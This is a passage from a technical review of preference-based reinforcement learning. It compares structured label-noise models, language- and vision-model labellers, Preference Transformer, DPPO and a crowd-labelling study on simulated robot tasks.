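| Margin | The current reward model gives the clips nearly equal returns |
| Distance hybrid | A weighted mix of distance and margin |
| VAE hybrid | A weighted mix of VAE and margin |
| Magnitude hybrid | A weighted mix of magnitude and margin |
| Adversarial | The current reward model finds the wrong answer most plausible |

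One formula for distance noise sets the teacher's probability of error to N = min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between the two clips. The teacher is wrong 25% of the time at a distance of 2 and always wrong at a distance of 1 or less.

This is an unrealistic model of confusion, because a person who cannot tell two clips apart guesses and is right half the time. Margin noise has the same problem. At a rate of 40%, it reverses every label among the 40% of pairs with the closest predicted returns. Someone who guessed on those pairs would get 20% of all labels wrong, and the right and wrong guesses would roughly cancel out, whereas reversed labels teach the reward model that the worse clip is better. Mu and colleagues' teacher is more realistic in this respect because it guesses.

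Margin noise also depends on the learner, because the teacher has to look up the reward model's predictions. A human teacher could not do this, although pairs with similar predictions may often look similar too. Two methods with the same rate of margin noise get errors on different pairs, because each has its own reward model.

The formula for magnitude noise raises a different difficulty. If Δ is the first clip's average torque minus the second's, then

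N = logistic[log(1 + |Δ|) × sign(Δ)].

This gives 1/2 when the torques are equal, 2/3 when Δ is 1 and 1/3 when Δ is −1. The result depends on which clip comes first, although the paper assumes order does not matter. If the order is random, the result averages 1/2. The experiments must have needed an additional rule to reach an error rate of 10%.

### Results with RIME

Li and colleagues tested RIME on Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped, and on three robot-arm tasks. They set the proportion of wrong labels to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% and ran each combination five times. The table shows RIME's average final return in three of the conditions.

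| Noise | Walker, 30% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 309 | 575 |
| Distance | 517 | 270 | 443 |
| VAE | 663 | 212 | 402 |
| Magnitude | 625 | 114 | 568 |
| Margin | 498 | 2 | 460 |
| Distance hybrid | 369 | 0 | 326 |
| VAE hybrid | 267 | 251 | 523 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 338 | 79 | 478 |
| Adversarial | 550 | 26 | 508 |

The same proportion of wrong labels can do very different amounts of damage, depending on the type of noise. On HalfCheetah with 40% wrong labels, the agent still learned something under uniform noise but nothing under distance hybrid noise. On Walker with 30% wrong labels, magnitude noise did much less damage than uniform noise.

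Across the three tasks and four rates, the structured types of noise gave lower returns than uniform noise in 65 of 96 comparisons. Returns were lower in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but in only 11 of 32 on Walker. Even adversarial noise, which Li and colleagues designed to get past RIME's filter, gave higher returns than uniform noise on Walker at every rate. Many of the individual differences are uncertain because each result comes from five runs and the standard deviations often exceed 100.

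RIME's threshold helps to explain why margin noise is hard to detect. If the reward model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, a wrong label has a loss of only 0.69. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on Walker, the threshold settled at 0.97, so a filter set there would keep the label. Errors on visibly similar clips are just as hard to detect but often do less harm, because similar clips usually earn similar rewards. For magnitude noise, Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can detect the link between large torques and wrong labels.

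Hybrid noise was often the most damaging, but the comparison was not quite even. Li and colleagues tried several weights for magnitude hybrid noise and chose what they call the optimum for each task and error rate, whereas uniform noise has no such setting to adjust.

### The ranking of methods changes with the teacher

Li and colleagues ran the same tests with three methods that do not look for wrong labels, PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF. RUNE extends PEBBLE by also rewarding the agent for exploring where its reward models disagree, and SURF extends it by using the reward model's confident predictions as extra labels. These are the average returns on HalfCheetah with 40% wrong labels.

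| Method | Uniform noise | Distance hybrid noise |
|---|---|---|
| RIME | 309 | 0 |
| RUNE | 296 | 240 |
| PEBBLE | 234 | 280 |
| SURF | 71 | 73 |

RIME ranks first with the Mistake teacher and last with the other. An experimenter who used only the Mistake teacher would conclude that filtering helps slightly on this task and miss a case where it ruins the result. RIME probably fails in that case because its filter reinforces the reward model's mistakes. Once wrong labels have skewed the model, correct labels look suspect, and RIME discards or reverses them.

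The two contrasts in RIME's results also disappear or reverse with PEBBLE. On HalfCheetah at 40%, PEBBLE scored slightly higher with distance hybrid noise than with uniform noise. On Walker at 30%, it scored 209 with magnitude noise and 535 with uniform noise, whereas RIME had done much better with magnitude noise. How much each kind of noise hurts therefore depends on how the method uses the labels.

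Li and colleagues state that RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Their tables of final returns give lower figures. Across uniform noise and seven structured kinds, each at four rates, another method had a higher average return than RIME in 26 of 32 cases on HalfCheetah (81%), 16 on Walker (50%) and 9 on Quadruped (28%). Some of these differences are trivial, such as 560.1 against 560.8 on Walker. RIME's advantage clearly depends on the teacher, but on Quadruped it usually persisted when the teacher changed.

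Knowing which labels are likely to be wrong makes the errors easier to handle. On Walker with distance noise, Li and colleagues ranked the pairs by how likely their labels were to be wrong and trained only on the safest ones. This consistently beat RIME when they knew the true error rate. At rates of 30% and 40%, even assuming that half the labels were unsafe helped. The method requires knowing what kind of mistakes the teacher makes, which an experimenter knows for a scripted teacher but would have to find out for a human one.

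### Language models and vision models as teachers

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which take in images and text, as teachers. The models made their own mistakes, so no error formula was needed. The researchers asked three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, an open family that newer models have since overtaken, which of two still images was closer to a goal. The tasks included CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, and Soccer, in which a robot arm has to move a ball into a goal. For comparison, they trained agents on labels with the same proportion of uniform errors.

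| Task and model size | Wrong labels | Return, model's labels | Return, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model mislabeled nearly half the CartPole pairs, but an agent trained on its labels still learned to balance the pole. An agent trained on labels with errors spread uniformly across pairs at the same rate failed completely. Li and colleagues found that most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, such as a pole leaning slightly left and one leaning slightly right.

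Suppose that the two clips are almost identical in 900 of 1,000 pairs and clearly different in the other 100. A teacher that guesses on the close pairs and always labels the clear ones correctly makes about 450 mistakes. A teacher with a 45% chance of error on every pair also makes about 450 mistakes, but about 45 of them are on the clear pairs.

The results for the larger models do not support the same conclusion. On CartPole, agents did better with uniform errors than with labels from either larger model, but each larger-model result comes from a single run. On Soccer, no agent solved the task with any of the teachers. Some mistakes there were unrelated to how similar the clips were. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the model's output described it as out of view.

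*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* took its prompts from *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which had used a vision-language model to label pairs of images. *RL-VLM-F* measured the labels' accuracy at each of ten levels of difference in task progress, which is a more useful description of a teacher than one overall error rate. On every task, the model gave more correct labels than wrong ones.

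In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to replace the scripted teacher, arguing that a teacher with access to the true reward defeats the purpose of learning from preferences. Their method, RL-SaLLM-F, turns each ten-step segment into text that lists the positions of the robot's hand, the object and the target. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, then labels pairs of these texts.

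When Tu and colleagues simply replaced PEBBLE's scripted teacher with this model on Button Press, the labels were 58% accurate and the agent learned little. Early in training, the agent usually fails in both clips, and without the true reward it is unclear which failure is better. RL-SaLLM-F includes two remedies.

1. It asks about each pair twice, with the clips in opposite orders, and discards the pair if the answers conflict. This removed between 34% and 38% of pairs on the four tasks where Tu and colleagues measured it, and raised accuracy on Button Press to 65%.
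2. It asks the model to write an imaginary segment that starts from the same state as the better clip and comes closer to the goal. It then adds a label that prefers the imaginary segment. The movement does not have to be physically possible, because the method uses it only to train the reward model.

With both remedies, accuracy on Button Press rose to 72%. Part of the gain is indirect, because as the agent improves, its clips differ more and become easier to compare. Across eight Meta-world tasks with five runs each, RL-SaLLM-F did about as well overall as PEBBLE with a scripted teacher, though it learned more slowly on some tasks. In a test on Drawer Open, the larger GPT-4o gave more accurate labels and called more pairs equal, at about 20 times the price.

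RL-SaLLM-F trains without the true reward, but it still needs exact positions, which a camera does not supply directly. The accuracy figures also still use the scripted teacher's choices as the correct answers, so every disagreement counts as an error by the language model. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these disagreements may reflect the scripted teacher's bias, because it ranks clips by any difference in reward, however small.

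Researchers still use random flips to simulate these models' errors. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) studies label quality by replacing the vision-language model with an oracle that errs at a fixed rate. The CartPole result suggests that estimates of the damage from such a test can be badly wrong, since a model's errors and random errors at the same rate can lead to opposite outcomes.

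### The standard is still the true reward

Structured errors make scripted teachers more realistic by letting the chance of a mistake depend on the clips. They don't change the segment score, so the correct answer is still the clip with more true reward. If a person consistently prefers a slow, steady walk to a fast, unstable one that has more true reward, Li and colleagues' formula can reproduce these choices only as mistakes, and a method that removes this "noise" would remove the person's preference.

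*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids partial return because it concludes, citing the delivery-task findings of Knox and colleagues, that labels based on summed reward do not match human judgements of short segments. It simulates preferences between complete attempts, accepting that this makes it harder for the learner to work out which steps deserved the credit.

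How often people make each kind of error is still unknown. Li and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so their rates of 10% to 40% are assumptions. The tests in *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY* support the idea that close pairs are harder to judge, but in both papers the authors labelled small numbers of clips from tasks they knew well. *STAIR* (2025) also used its authors' own labels, with 20 answers per task in one experiment and an option to call two clips indistinguishable.

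*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected feedback from a larger group of 50 people, who responded continuously while an agent played instead of comparing pairs of clips. They often responded very differently to nearly identical behaviour at different times. The paper takes this as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent, but it could also mean that people expected more from the agent as it improved. A scripted teacher whose errors depend only on the two clips cannot reproduce such a shift in expectations.

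Asking the same people about the same pairs more than once would help tell these explanations apart. Someone who guesses on a close pair will often change their answer, while someone who wants something other than the true reward will usually repeat it.

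## Preference Transformer and later tests with both kinds of label

Another way to study human labels is to train the same learner on human labels and on scripted ones, and compare the resulting agents. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) did this with three reward models on twelve sets of recorded behaviour. The standard reward model did much worse with human labels on some tasks, while the paper's new model did about as well on average with either kind. Kim, Park and colleagues concluded that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading.

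### A weighted sum of rewards that can depend on history

The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that the reward for a step depends only on the state and action at that step, and that every step in a segment counts equally. Kim and colleagues doubt both assumptions. People watch a clip from beginning to end, so an early event can change how they judge a later one, and striking moments may count for more than the rest. Their model keeps the logistic rule but replaces the partial return with

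G = w(1) r(1) + w(2) r(2) + … + w(H) r(H).

The reward r(t) can depend on everything in the segment up to step t, and the weight w(t) can depend on the whole segment. If r(t) depends only on step t and every weight is 1, G is the partial return, so the standard model is a special case.

Suppose a robot walks well for 90 steps, earning a reward of 1 at each, then falls and earns nothing for the last ten. In another clip it walks more slowly and earns 0.8 at each of 100 steps. The partial returns are 90 and 80, so the standard model favours the clip with the fall. If the ten steps after the fall get half of the total weight, the weighted averages are 0.5 and 0.8, which favours the slower clip. B-Pref's Myopic teacher also weights steps unequally, but only by their position in the clip, whereas this weighting could count a fall near the beginning just as much.

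History matters when the current state does not show how much of a task the robot has completed. Kim and colleagues trained Hopper, a one-legged robot, to turn two backflips in a single jump. The robot can be in the same position in the first flip as in the second, so a reward based only on the current state cannot count the flips. Preference Transformer learned the double backflip from 300 human labels, but the standard model failed.

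A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, computes the rewards and weights. For each step i, it divides a total of 1 among all H steps. If a(i, t) is the share that goes to step t, then

w(t) = [a(1, t) + a(2, t) + … + a(H, t)] / H.

These weights add up to 1, whereas the standard model's add up to H. With segments of 100 steps, the network can still reproduce the standard model by giving every step a weight of 0.01 and making the rewards 100 times larger.

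### Labels from the authors

The experiments were offline, so the agent learned from existing recordings and did not act during training. Kim and colleagues drew pairs of segments at random from the recordings, labelled them and fitted a reward model. They then used it to assign a reward to every recorded step and trained a policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm that learns from recorded data.

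Each of the three groups of tasks had four datasets. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal. In the locomotion tasks, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d move to the right. In Robosuite, a robot arm lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin.

| Tasks | Recordings | Human labels per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Medium mazes | 100 |
| AntMaze | Large mazes | 1,000 |
| Locomotion | Medium-expert: half from an expert agent, half from a partly trained one | 100 |
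| Locomotion | Medium-replay: the stored experience of a partly trained agent | 500 |
| Robosuite | One skilled human operator | 100 |
| Robosuite | Six operators of varying skill | 500 |

The authors gave all the human labels themselves, arguing that robotics experts give cleaner labels than crowd workers. They left tests with crowd workers to future work, and a later project ran such tests with a larger set of labels.

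The human labellers also worked from written rules. For Hopper, they had to prefer the robot that moved further to the right while using little energy, but mark it down if it landed unsteadily. Hopper's true reward combines forward speed, a penalty for effort and a bonus for staying up. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) treats the instructions as close enough to this reward that agreement with it can measure how well a method followed the human labels. The experts who gave these labels were therefore judging by nearly the same criteria as the oracle, much like the contractors of Christiano and colleagues.

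Kim and colleagues report at most ten minutes of human labelling time for several datasets with 500 labels, or at most 1.2 seconds per pair. Each clip lasted three seconds, so that is too little time to play even one clip at normal speed. Either the labellers did not watch the clips in full or some of the reported times are wrong.

### Scores with human and scripted labels

The scripted teacher was an oracle. The table gives averages over four datasets, with eight runs on each. For AntMaze and locomotion, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Robosuite scores are success rates in per cent. The "history only" model uses an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences. Its rewards can depend on history, but it weights every step equally.

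| Tasks | Labels | Standard model | History only | Transformer | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26 | 39 | 50 | 59 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 80 | 86 | 80 | 84 |
| Robosuite | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |
| Robosuite | Scripted | 77 | 73 | 78 | 79 |

The choice of teacher matters most for the locomotion results. With scripted labels, the standard model and the transformer score the same and the history-only model scores highest, but with human labels the transformer leads the standard model by 21 points.

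Much of that lead comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, where the standard model scored 63 with scripted labels and 12 with human ones. That drop accounts for three quarters of the fall in its locomotion average. On the two Walker2d datasets, the model did about as well or better with human labels.

The kind of label can greatly change the transformer's score on individual datasets, even though its averages are stable. When human labels replaced scripted ones, its score rose from 23 to 42 on one large maze dataset and fell from 45 to 20 on the other. These two changes almost cancel out in the average.

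All eight runs on a dataset used the same human labels, so the differences between them reflect chance in training. They don't measure how much the result would have changed if someone else had labelled the pairs.

These scores come from the true reward, even when the labels came from people. Kim and colleagues also compared trained AntMaze agents by eye, without knowing which reward model each had been trained with, and preferred those trained with the transformer to those trained with either of the other two models. This check does not depend on the true reward, but the judges were again the authors, and they skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally.

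### An ant that walks the wrong way

Kim and colleagues also measured how often the human and scripted teachers agreed. They call the rate of disagreement "quite high" on all tasks but give no number in the text. They note that Knox and colleagues had already seen such disagreement in grid worlds, and they call for a new benchmark because existing ones with synthetic preferences may not be enough.

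An overall rate would be hard to interpret anyway. The labellers could call two clips equal, but the scripted rule always produces a winner. Random pairs also include some nearly equal clips, and even people who share the oracle's standard will sometimes disagree with it about those.

In one pair from AntMaze, the human teacher considered which way the ant was walking, and the scripted teacher did not. To see how this can happen, suppose the reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. One ant starts 4 metres from the goal and walks away until it is 6 metres away. Another starts 9 metres away and walks to within 7 metres. Over 100 steps at a steady speed, their partial returns are about −500 and −800, so an oracle prefers the ant that is walking the wrong way. A regret teacher would prefer the other ant, because its steps bring it closer to the goal.

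In another example, the scripted teacher chose an ant that was nearer the goal but had flipped over, while the human teacher chose the one still on its feet. Under the labelling instructions, labellers had to mark down an ant that was falling or moving away from the goal, even if it was closer. The human labels in these pairs therefore follow a rule that is not part of the true reward.

These examples are good evidence that the oracle and the labellers used different standards, but weaker evidence for the new preference model. A simulated ant's state includes its position, orientation and speed, so an ordinary reward function, without memory or unequal weights, can favour moving towards the goal and penalise lying upside down.

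It is also unclear which reward the AntMaze oracle used. The paper describes the task's reward as sparse: the ant earns nothing until it is close to the goal, so most pairs would tie at 0. Yet in the example, the scripted teacher prefers one ant because it is closer. That would require either a reward that increases as the ant gets closer or an ant already close enough to the goal to earn the sparse reward.

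### Three explanations for the gap

The standard model may do worse with human labels because it assumes that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards. If they give extra weight to a fall or a change of direction, the model can infer the wrong rewards from their choices. The locomotion averages fit this explanation, since the transformer's advantage over the standard model appears only with human labels.

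Label noise could produce the same pattern. The oracle never makes a mistake, but people do, especially if they spend about a second on each pair, and the standard model might be more sensitive to wrong labels. Kim and colleagues could have tested this by using B-Pref's Mistake teacher, which was already available, to reverse some of the oracle's labels and then training both models again, but they did not. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* later reversed 10%, 20% and 40% of the non-neutral labels in preference datasets. That measures how well methods perform with extra errors, but not how many errors the human labels already contained.

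The networks also differ. The standard model was a small network with two hidden layers, while the new one was a transformer with its own training settings. On AntMaze with oracle labels, the transformer scored 50 and the standard model scored 26. The oracle's labels contain no errors and come from the segment score that the standard model assumes, so neither label noise nor a wrong segment score can explain this 24-point lead. With human labels the lead was 29 points, so most of the AntMaze result may have little to do with how people judge clips.

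Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses history to produce a reward that is easier to learn from. This is plausible, but the experiment changes the network, the use of history and the weights together. The history-only model does not fully separate these changes, because it uses a different kind of network from the other two models. A transformer with equal weights, and another given only the current step, would have isolated each change.

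The role of the weights is even less clear when the agent learns from the trained reward model. The agent receives r(t) at each step without the weights w(t), which can affect it only indirectly, by changing which rewards the network learns. The policy also sees only the current state, even if its reward depends on earlier ones. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) notes that methods with history-dependent rewards still rely on training algorithms that assume rewards don't depend on history. When Kim and colleagues added the previous step's predicted reward to what the policy sees, the transformer's average fell from 49 to 38 on AntMaze and from 84 to 77 on locomotion. They attribute the drop to settings that had been tuned for policies without history.

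A fault in AntMaze itself adds to the uncertainty. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* reports that the recordings use a new random goal in each episode, while the test environment uses the same goal every time. When the test goals were also random, the average score of IQL trained on the true reward fell from 61 to 7. The fault affects every column of the AntMaze results, so it does not obviously favour one kind of label, but the scores are a poor measure of how well the agents can find a goal.

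### A baseline that needed human labels

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* left AntMaze out for this reason and tested its method, DPPO, on other tasks. DPPO trains a network to predict which of two segments a teacher will prefer. It then trains a policy to choose actions close to those in the preferred segment and further from those in the other. It never estimates a reward for each step, so it does not require preferences to depend on a sum of rewards.

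The human labels for Hopper and Walker2d came from Kim and colleagues. The DPPO team labelled the HalfCheetah clips themselves under a similar protocol. They compared DPPO with two versions of the transformer method, which had the same kind of reward model but trained the policy with different algorithms. One used IQL, as before, and the other used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions that are not in the recordings. With human labels, DPPO averaged 79 over six locomotion datasets, compared with 68 for the transformer with IQL and 62 with CQL.

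DPPO and the IQL version gave similar results with labels from an oracle teacher and with human labels, but the CQL version did much worse with the oracle's labels. The paper concludes that human and scripted preferences differ and should not be treated as interchangeable.

This result is the opposite of the standard model's fall on Hopper. Human mistakes cannot explain it, because the scripted labels, which contain no mistakes, gave the worse agent. The IQL version learned well from a reward model trained on the same scripted labels, so the damage must depend on how CQL responds to the rewards that the model learned from them.

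One possible explanation is the scale of those rewards, which tends to be larger with an oracle's labels. CQL balances reward against a penalty of fixed strength, so larger rewards can change what it learns. The paper does not test this explanation, but it does show that the choice of policy algorithm alone can determine whether a comparison finds a difference between human and scripted labels.

The same experiments include a partial replication. Kim and colleagues reported an average of 85, with a standard deviation of 4, for their transformer with human labels on Hopper medium-replay. In the DPPO paper, their published code averaged 60 on the same label set, with a standard deviation of 26 over five runs. This 25-point gap is larger than many of the differences between human and scripted labels.

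On a task where a simulated hand with 24 controls has to turn a pen, DPPO trained on human labels averaged 76 across two datasets, compared with 53 for IQL and 43 for CQL trained on the true reward. Human labels can thus produce a better agent than the true reward does, even when the true reward is used for scoring. The DPPO paper suggests that IQL and CQL may cope badly with so many controls, so the difference may come more from the training method than from the labels.

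Some papers use human labels only on additional tasks. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) supplements its scripted experiments with human-labelled datasets for the pen and button-pressing tasks. Its method did well, although DPPO was slightly ahead on the pen task. Such tests show that a method can learn from people, but it is impossible to tell what difference the teacher made because the task changed too.

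### Ten human labels per dataset

Luu and colleagues compared human and scripted labels on the same seven datasets, with only ten labelled pairs in each. Their method, VOTP, uses a network trained on videos to find unlabelled pairs that resemble the labelled ones, then copies the preferences to them. It draws on 10,000 unlabelled pairs for locomotion and 50,000 for Meta-world's robot arm. The human labels for locomotion again came from Kim and colleagues, but those for the arm came from four people outside robotics. The table gives averages over five runs, with normalised scores for the first three datasets and success rates for the rest.

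| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Door Open | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Drawer Open | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Plate Slide | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep Into | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The identical scripted averages for Plate Slide and Sweep Into seem to be a coincidence rather than a copying error, because the paper's main results give the same two averages with different standard deviations, 5.4 for Plate Slide and 7.4 for Sweep Into. Only the standard deviation for Sweep Into appears to be wrong here, where the paper prints 5.4 for both tasks. The overall average of 78.6 does not change.

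The 3.1-point difference between the overall averages comes entirely from the two Walker2d datasets. Without them, human labels would be very slightly ahead. Luu and colleagues describe the change on Walker2d as a slight drop, which understates a fall from 108 to 91.

With only ten pairs, a few unusual choices by the labellers are enough to change the result, because VOTP copies each choice to many other clips. The labelling instructions might also explain that fall, since they told labellers to mark down a robot that walked on one leg, slipped or was about to fall, even if it covered more ground. But if those criteria were harmful, they should have hurt the standard model too, and it scored 108 when Kim and colleagues used 100 human labels on the same dataset, compared with 110 for scripted labels.

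Ten pairs are also too few for the close scores on the arm tasks to prove that people and the oracle agree. If most of the ten comparisons are easy, both teachers may give nearly the same answers, so the learner will receive nearly the same data from either. Copying the labels also adds errors. On Sweep Into, a third of the copied labels contradicted the true reward, which could hide a small difference between the original labels.

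The comparison leaves out Hopper medium-replay, the dataset on which Luu and colleagues found scripted labels ineffective. Kim and colleagues had found that scripted labels gave higher scores there for all three reward models. Luu and colleagues' finding is also hard to reconcile with their own result for a reference method, which scored 91 on this dataset and, by their description, learned from scripted labels on the additional pairs. Scripted labels may have failed because of a particular training setup, so the failure is weak evidence that scripted labels are a poor guide to Hopper's behaviour.

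### Volunteers who could see the returns

In all of these comparisons the labellers judged the clips by eye. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, displayed the partial return above each clip as well. Their method starts from a rough reward written in advance and uses preferences to learn a correction to it:

learned reward = prior reward + correction.

Five volunteers labelled clips of a Meta-world robot arm opening a window. The researchers gave them a description of the task and a short practice round, and asked them to avoid ties. Each training run used 400 labels, collected in batches of 20. The prior reward favoured moving the robot's hand closer to the object. With these labels, the new method learned faster than PEBBLE and reached higher success rates, as it had with scripted labels on other tasks.

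The paper shows one comparison between two clips with different returns, and reports that most labellers preferred the clip with the lower return in comparisons of this kind. Cao and colleagues explain that a clip can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. The window task's true reward fits this explanation because it depends on how close the window is to its open position and the hand is to the handle, with no separate penalty for awkward movement.

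Another explanation is that one clip started later in the task. If the window is already half open at the start, the arm can earn a high return while doing little. Someone who judges what the arm accomplished during the clip would prefer a clip with a lower return, as a regret teacher might. People's choices alone do not show which of these reasons they had.

The choice is more surprising because the volunteers saw the displayed numbers, which should have brought their answers closer to an oracle's. A similar display in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' first experiment moved people towards the partial-return model. But Cao and colleagues don't report how many comparisons went against the return or how large the majority was, so the example shows only that such disagreements happen.

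They also ran no scripted teacher on the window task, which they used only for the human study. They tested B-Pref's Stoc and Mistake teachers on Button Press. When the Mistake teacher reversed 10% of labels, the original method succeeded in 16% of attempts, and adding their prior reward raised that to 99%. If they had also run those teachers on the window task and counted how often each agreed with the volunteers on the same pairs, they would have shown whether either kind of simulated error resembles what the volunteers did.

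## A crowd study of standing, walking and running

Metcalf and colleagues at Apple ran a much larger experiment than Cao and colleagues to test whether the oracle teacher is a fair substitute for people. They also measured how often people and a scripted teacher agree on the same pairs, which Cao and colleagues did not. They trained a robot on three tasks, using either crowd labels or oracle labels. The crowd's labels worked better at the start of training, but the oracle's worked better at the end.

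### One robot, three tasks

The robot was the two-legged Walker, which had to stand, walk or run. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), who built these tasks for *DeepMind Control Suite*, set the true reward between 0 and 1 at each step. According to the formulas that Cao and colleagues give, three quarters of the standing reward depends on the height of the torso, with full marks from 1.2 metres upwards, and the rest depends on how upright it is. The walking reward is

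standing reward × (5m + 1) / 6,

where m is the forward speed in metres per second, counted as 0 if the robot moves backwards and as 1 if it moves faster than 1 m/s. A robot that stands perfectly still on the walking task therefore earns a sixth of full marks. Running has a much higher target speed, 8 m/s.

Training with the crowd went as follows.

1. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent acts at random and then explores without a task. Its behaviour up to this point is the same for every task and teacher.
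2. At step 10,000, and every 20,000 steps after that, the algorithm chooses 200 pairs on which its reward models disagree. The tenth and last round comes at step 190,000.
3. Fifty people judge each pair. They can choose either clip, call the two equal or answer that they cannot tell. The majority answer becomes the label, and the algorithm drops a pair if the majority could not tell. It never had to drop more than 27 pairs in a round.
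4. The reward model trains on 100 of the remaining pairs, drawn at random. The researchers made ten different draws for ten training runs.
5. After the last round, the agent trains until step 500,000 without new labels.

The oracle also supplied 1,000 labels over ten rounds. Other agents trained directly on the true reward, and Metcalf and colleagues used those agents' results to calculate normalised returns.

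A crowd of 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers. That is more than 370 hours of labelling at the rate of 750 answers an hour that Ibarz and colleagues estimated. Like most human labellers in earlier studies, these people worked from instructions. The walking instructions came from Christiano and colleagues, and Metcalf and colleagues wrote similar ones for standing and running.

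A majority of 50 is much more reliable than one person. If each person picks the better clip 60% of the time and they all judge independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. At 70%, the majority is almost always right. Voting removes random slips but not a preference that most of the crowd shares. The results are therefore weak evidence about projects with one labeller per pair. Metcalf and colleagues could have studied that case by drawing one of the 50 answers at random for each pair, but they trained only on majority labels.

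The ten runs with crowd labels are less independent than ten runs usually are. Two random draws of 100 pairs from the same 200 share about 50 pairs, and the same people labelled both draws, so the spread between runs does not indicate how the results would have differed with another crowd.

### Returns before and after the last labels

The table gives average normalised returns for the period in which labels were still arriving and for the period after the last round.

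| Task | Crowd, to step 190,000 | Oracle, to step 190,000 | Crowd, afterwards | Oracle, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The two teachers differ by at most 0.02 in the first period. In the second, the oracle leads by 0.35 on standing, 0.11 on walking and 0.07 on running. All three gaps are larger than the reported spreads of 0.03 to 0.05.

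The choice of teacher also changes which task looks easiest. The robot does best at standing when it learns from oracle labels, and an experimenter might consider that task almost solved. With crowd labels, it does clearly better at walking than at standing.

On average, the crowd-trained agents improved on all three tasks, though hardly at all on standing. They fell behind the oracle-trained agents because those improved more. Metcalf and colleagues describe the result as a drop in performance after the last round, but the averages do not show one.

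The paper attributes the gap to people being less able to guide the robot once its behaviour is close to the target. The learned reward function then fails to distinguish good behaviour from slightly better behaviour that it has not seen. This is plausible, but the gap opened when the labels stopped. The crowd's reward models may have had faults all along, and each new round of labels may have corrected them before the agent could exploit them. Christiano and colleagues had seen agents exploit such faults when all the labels came at the start. A few extra rounds of crowd labels after step 190,000 would have helped to separate the two explanations, because more labels should not close the gap if people cannot tell good behaviour from better.

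### The first round, with identical pairs

After the first round, the two teachers judged different clips, because each agent's behaviour depended on the labels it had already received. The first round is therefore the fairest comparison. The crowd judged the same 200 pairs once for each task, and the oracle then labelled the 173 left after the researchers removed the "cannot tell" pairs. Metcalf and colleagues trained agents for 20,000 steps on the resulting reward functions.

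| Task | Return, crowd labels | Return, oracle labels | Crowd labels that matched the oracle's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 58% |

Agents trained on the crowd's labels scored higher on every task than agents trained on the oracle's labels, even though the score was the same reward that the oracle used to label the clips.

Metcalf and colleagues think ties explain this. The crowd called some pairs equal, while the oracle always chose a winner. At this stage the robot mostly thrashes, and one clip may beat another only because the torso was a few centimetres higher. Choosing a winner in such a pair may do more harm than calling it a tie, as the results of B-Pref's Equal teacher on Quadruped suggested. Labelling the same 173 pairs with the Equal teacher would have been an easy way to test this explanation. If ties are what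 matters, the Equal teacher should have done about as well as the crowd.

The majority rule probably kept some useful information in the crowd's votes from reaching the learner. Metcalf and colleagues scored the vote on each pair from 0, for an even split, to 1, for a unanimous answer. (Their printed formula multiplies by √2 − 1, but it would have to divide by that number to reach 1.) Most pairs in the first round scored below 0.4. With two possible answers, this means the vote was closer than about 40 to 10. The majority rule gives a vote of 26 to 24 the same label as a vote of 50 to 0. A learner given the vote shares would have had some evidence of how far apart the clips were, which an oracle's labels do not contain.

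The paper also concludes that people's advantage is larger on easier tasks. The figures do not quite fit this conclusion, because the advantage was 0.12 on standing, which the paper describes as easy, and 0.18 on walking.

### How different labels can produce similar agents

Only 58% of the crowd's labels for running matched the oracle's, yet the two kinds of agent scored almost the same. Metcalf and colleagues take this as evidence that performance can be similar without high agreement.

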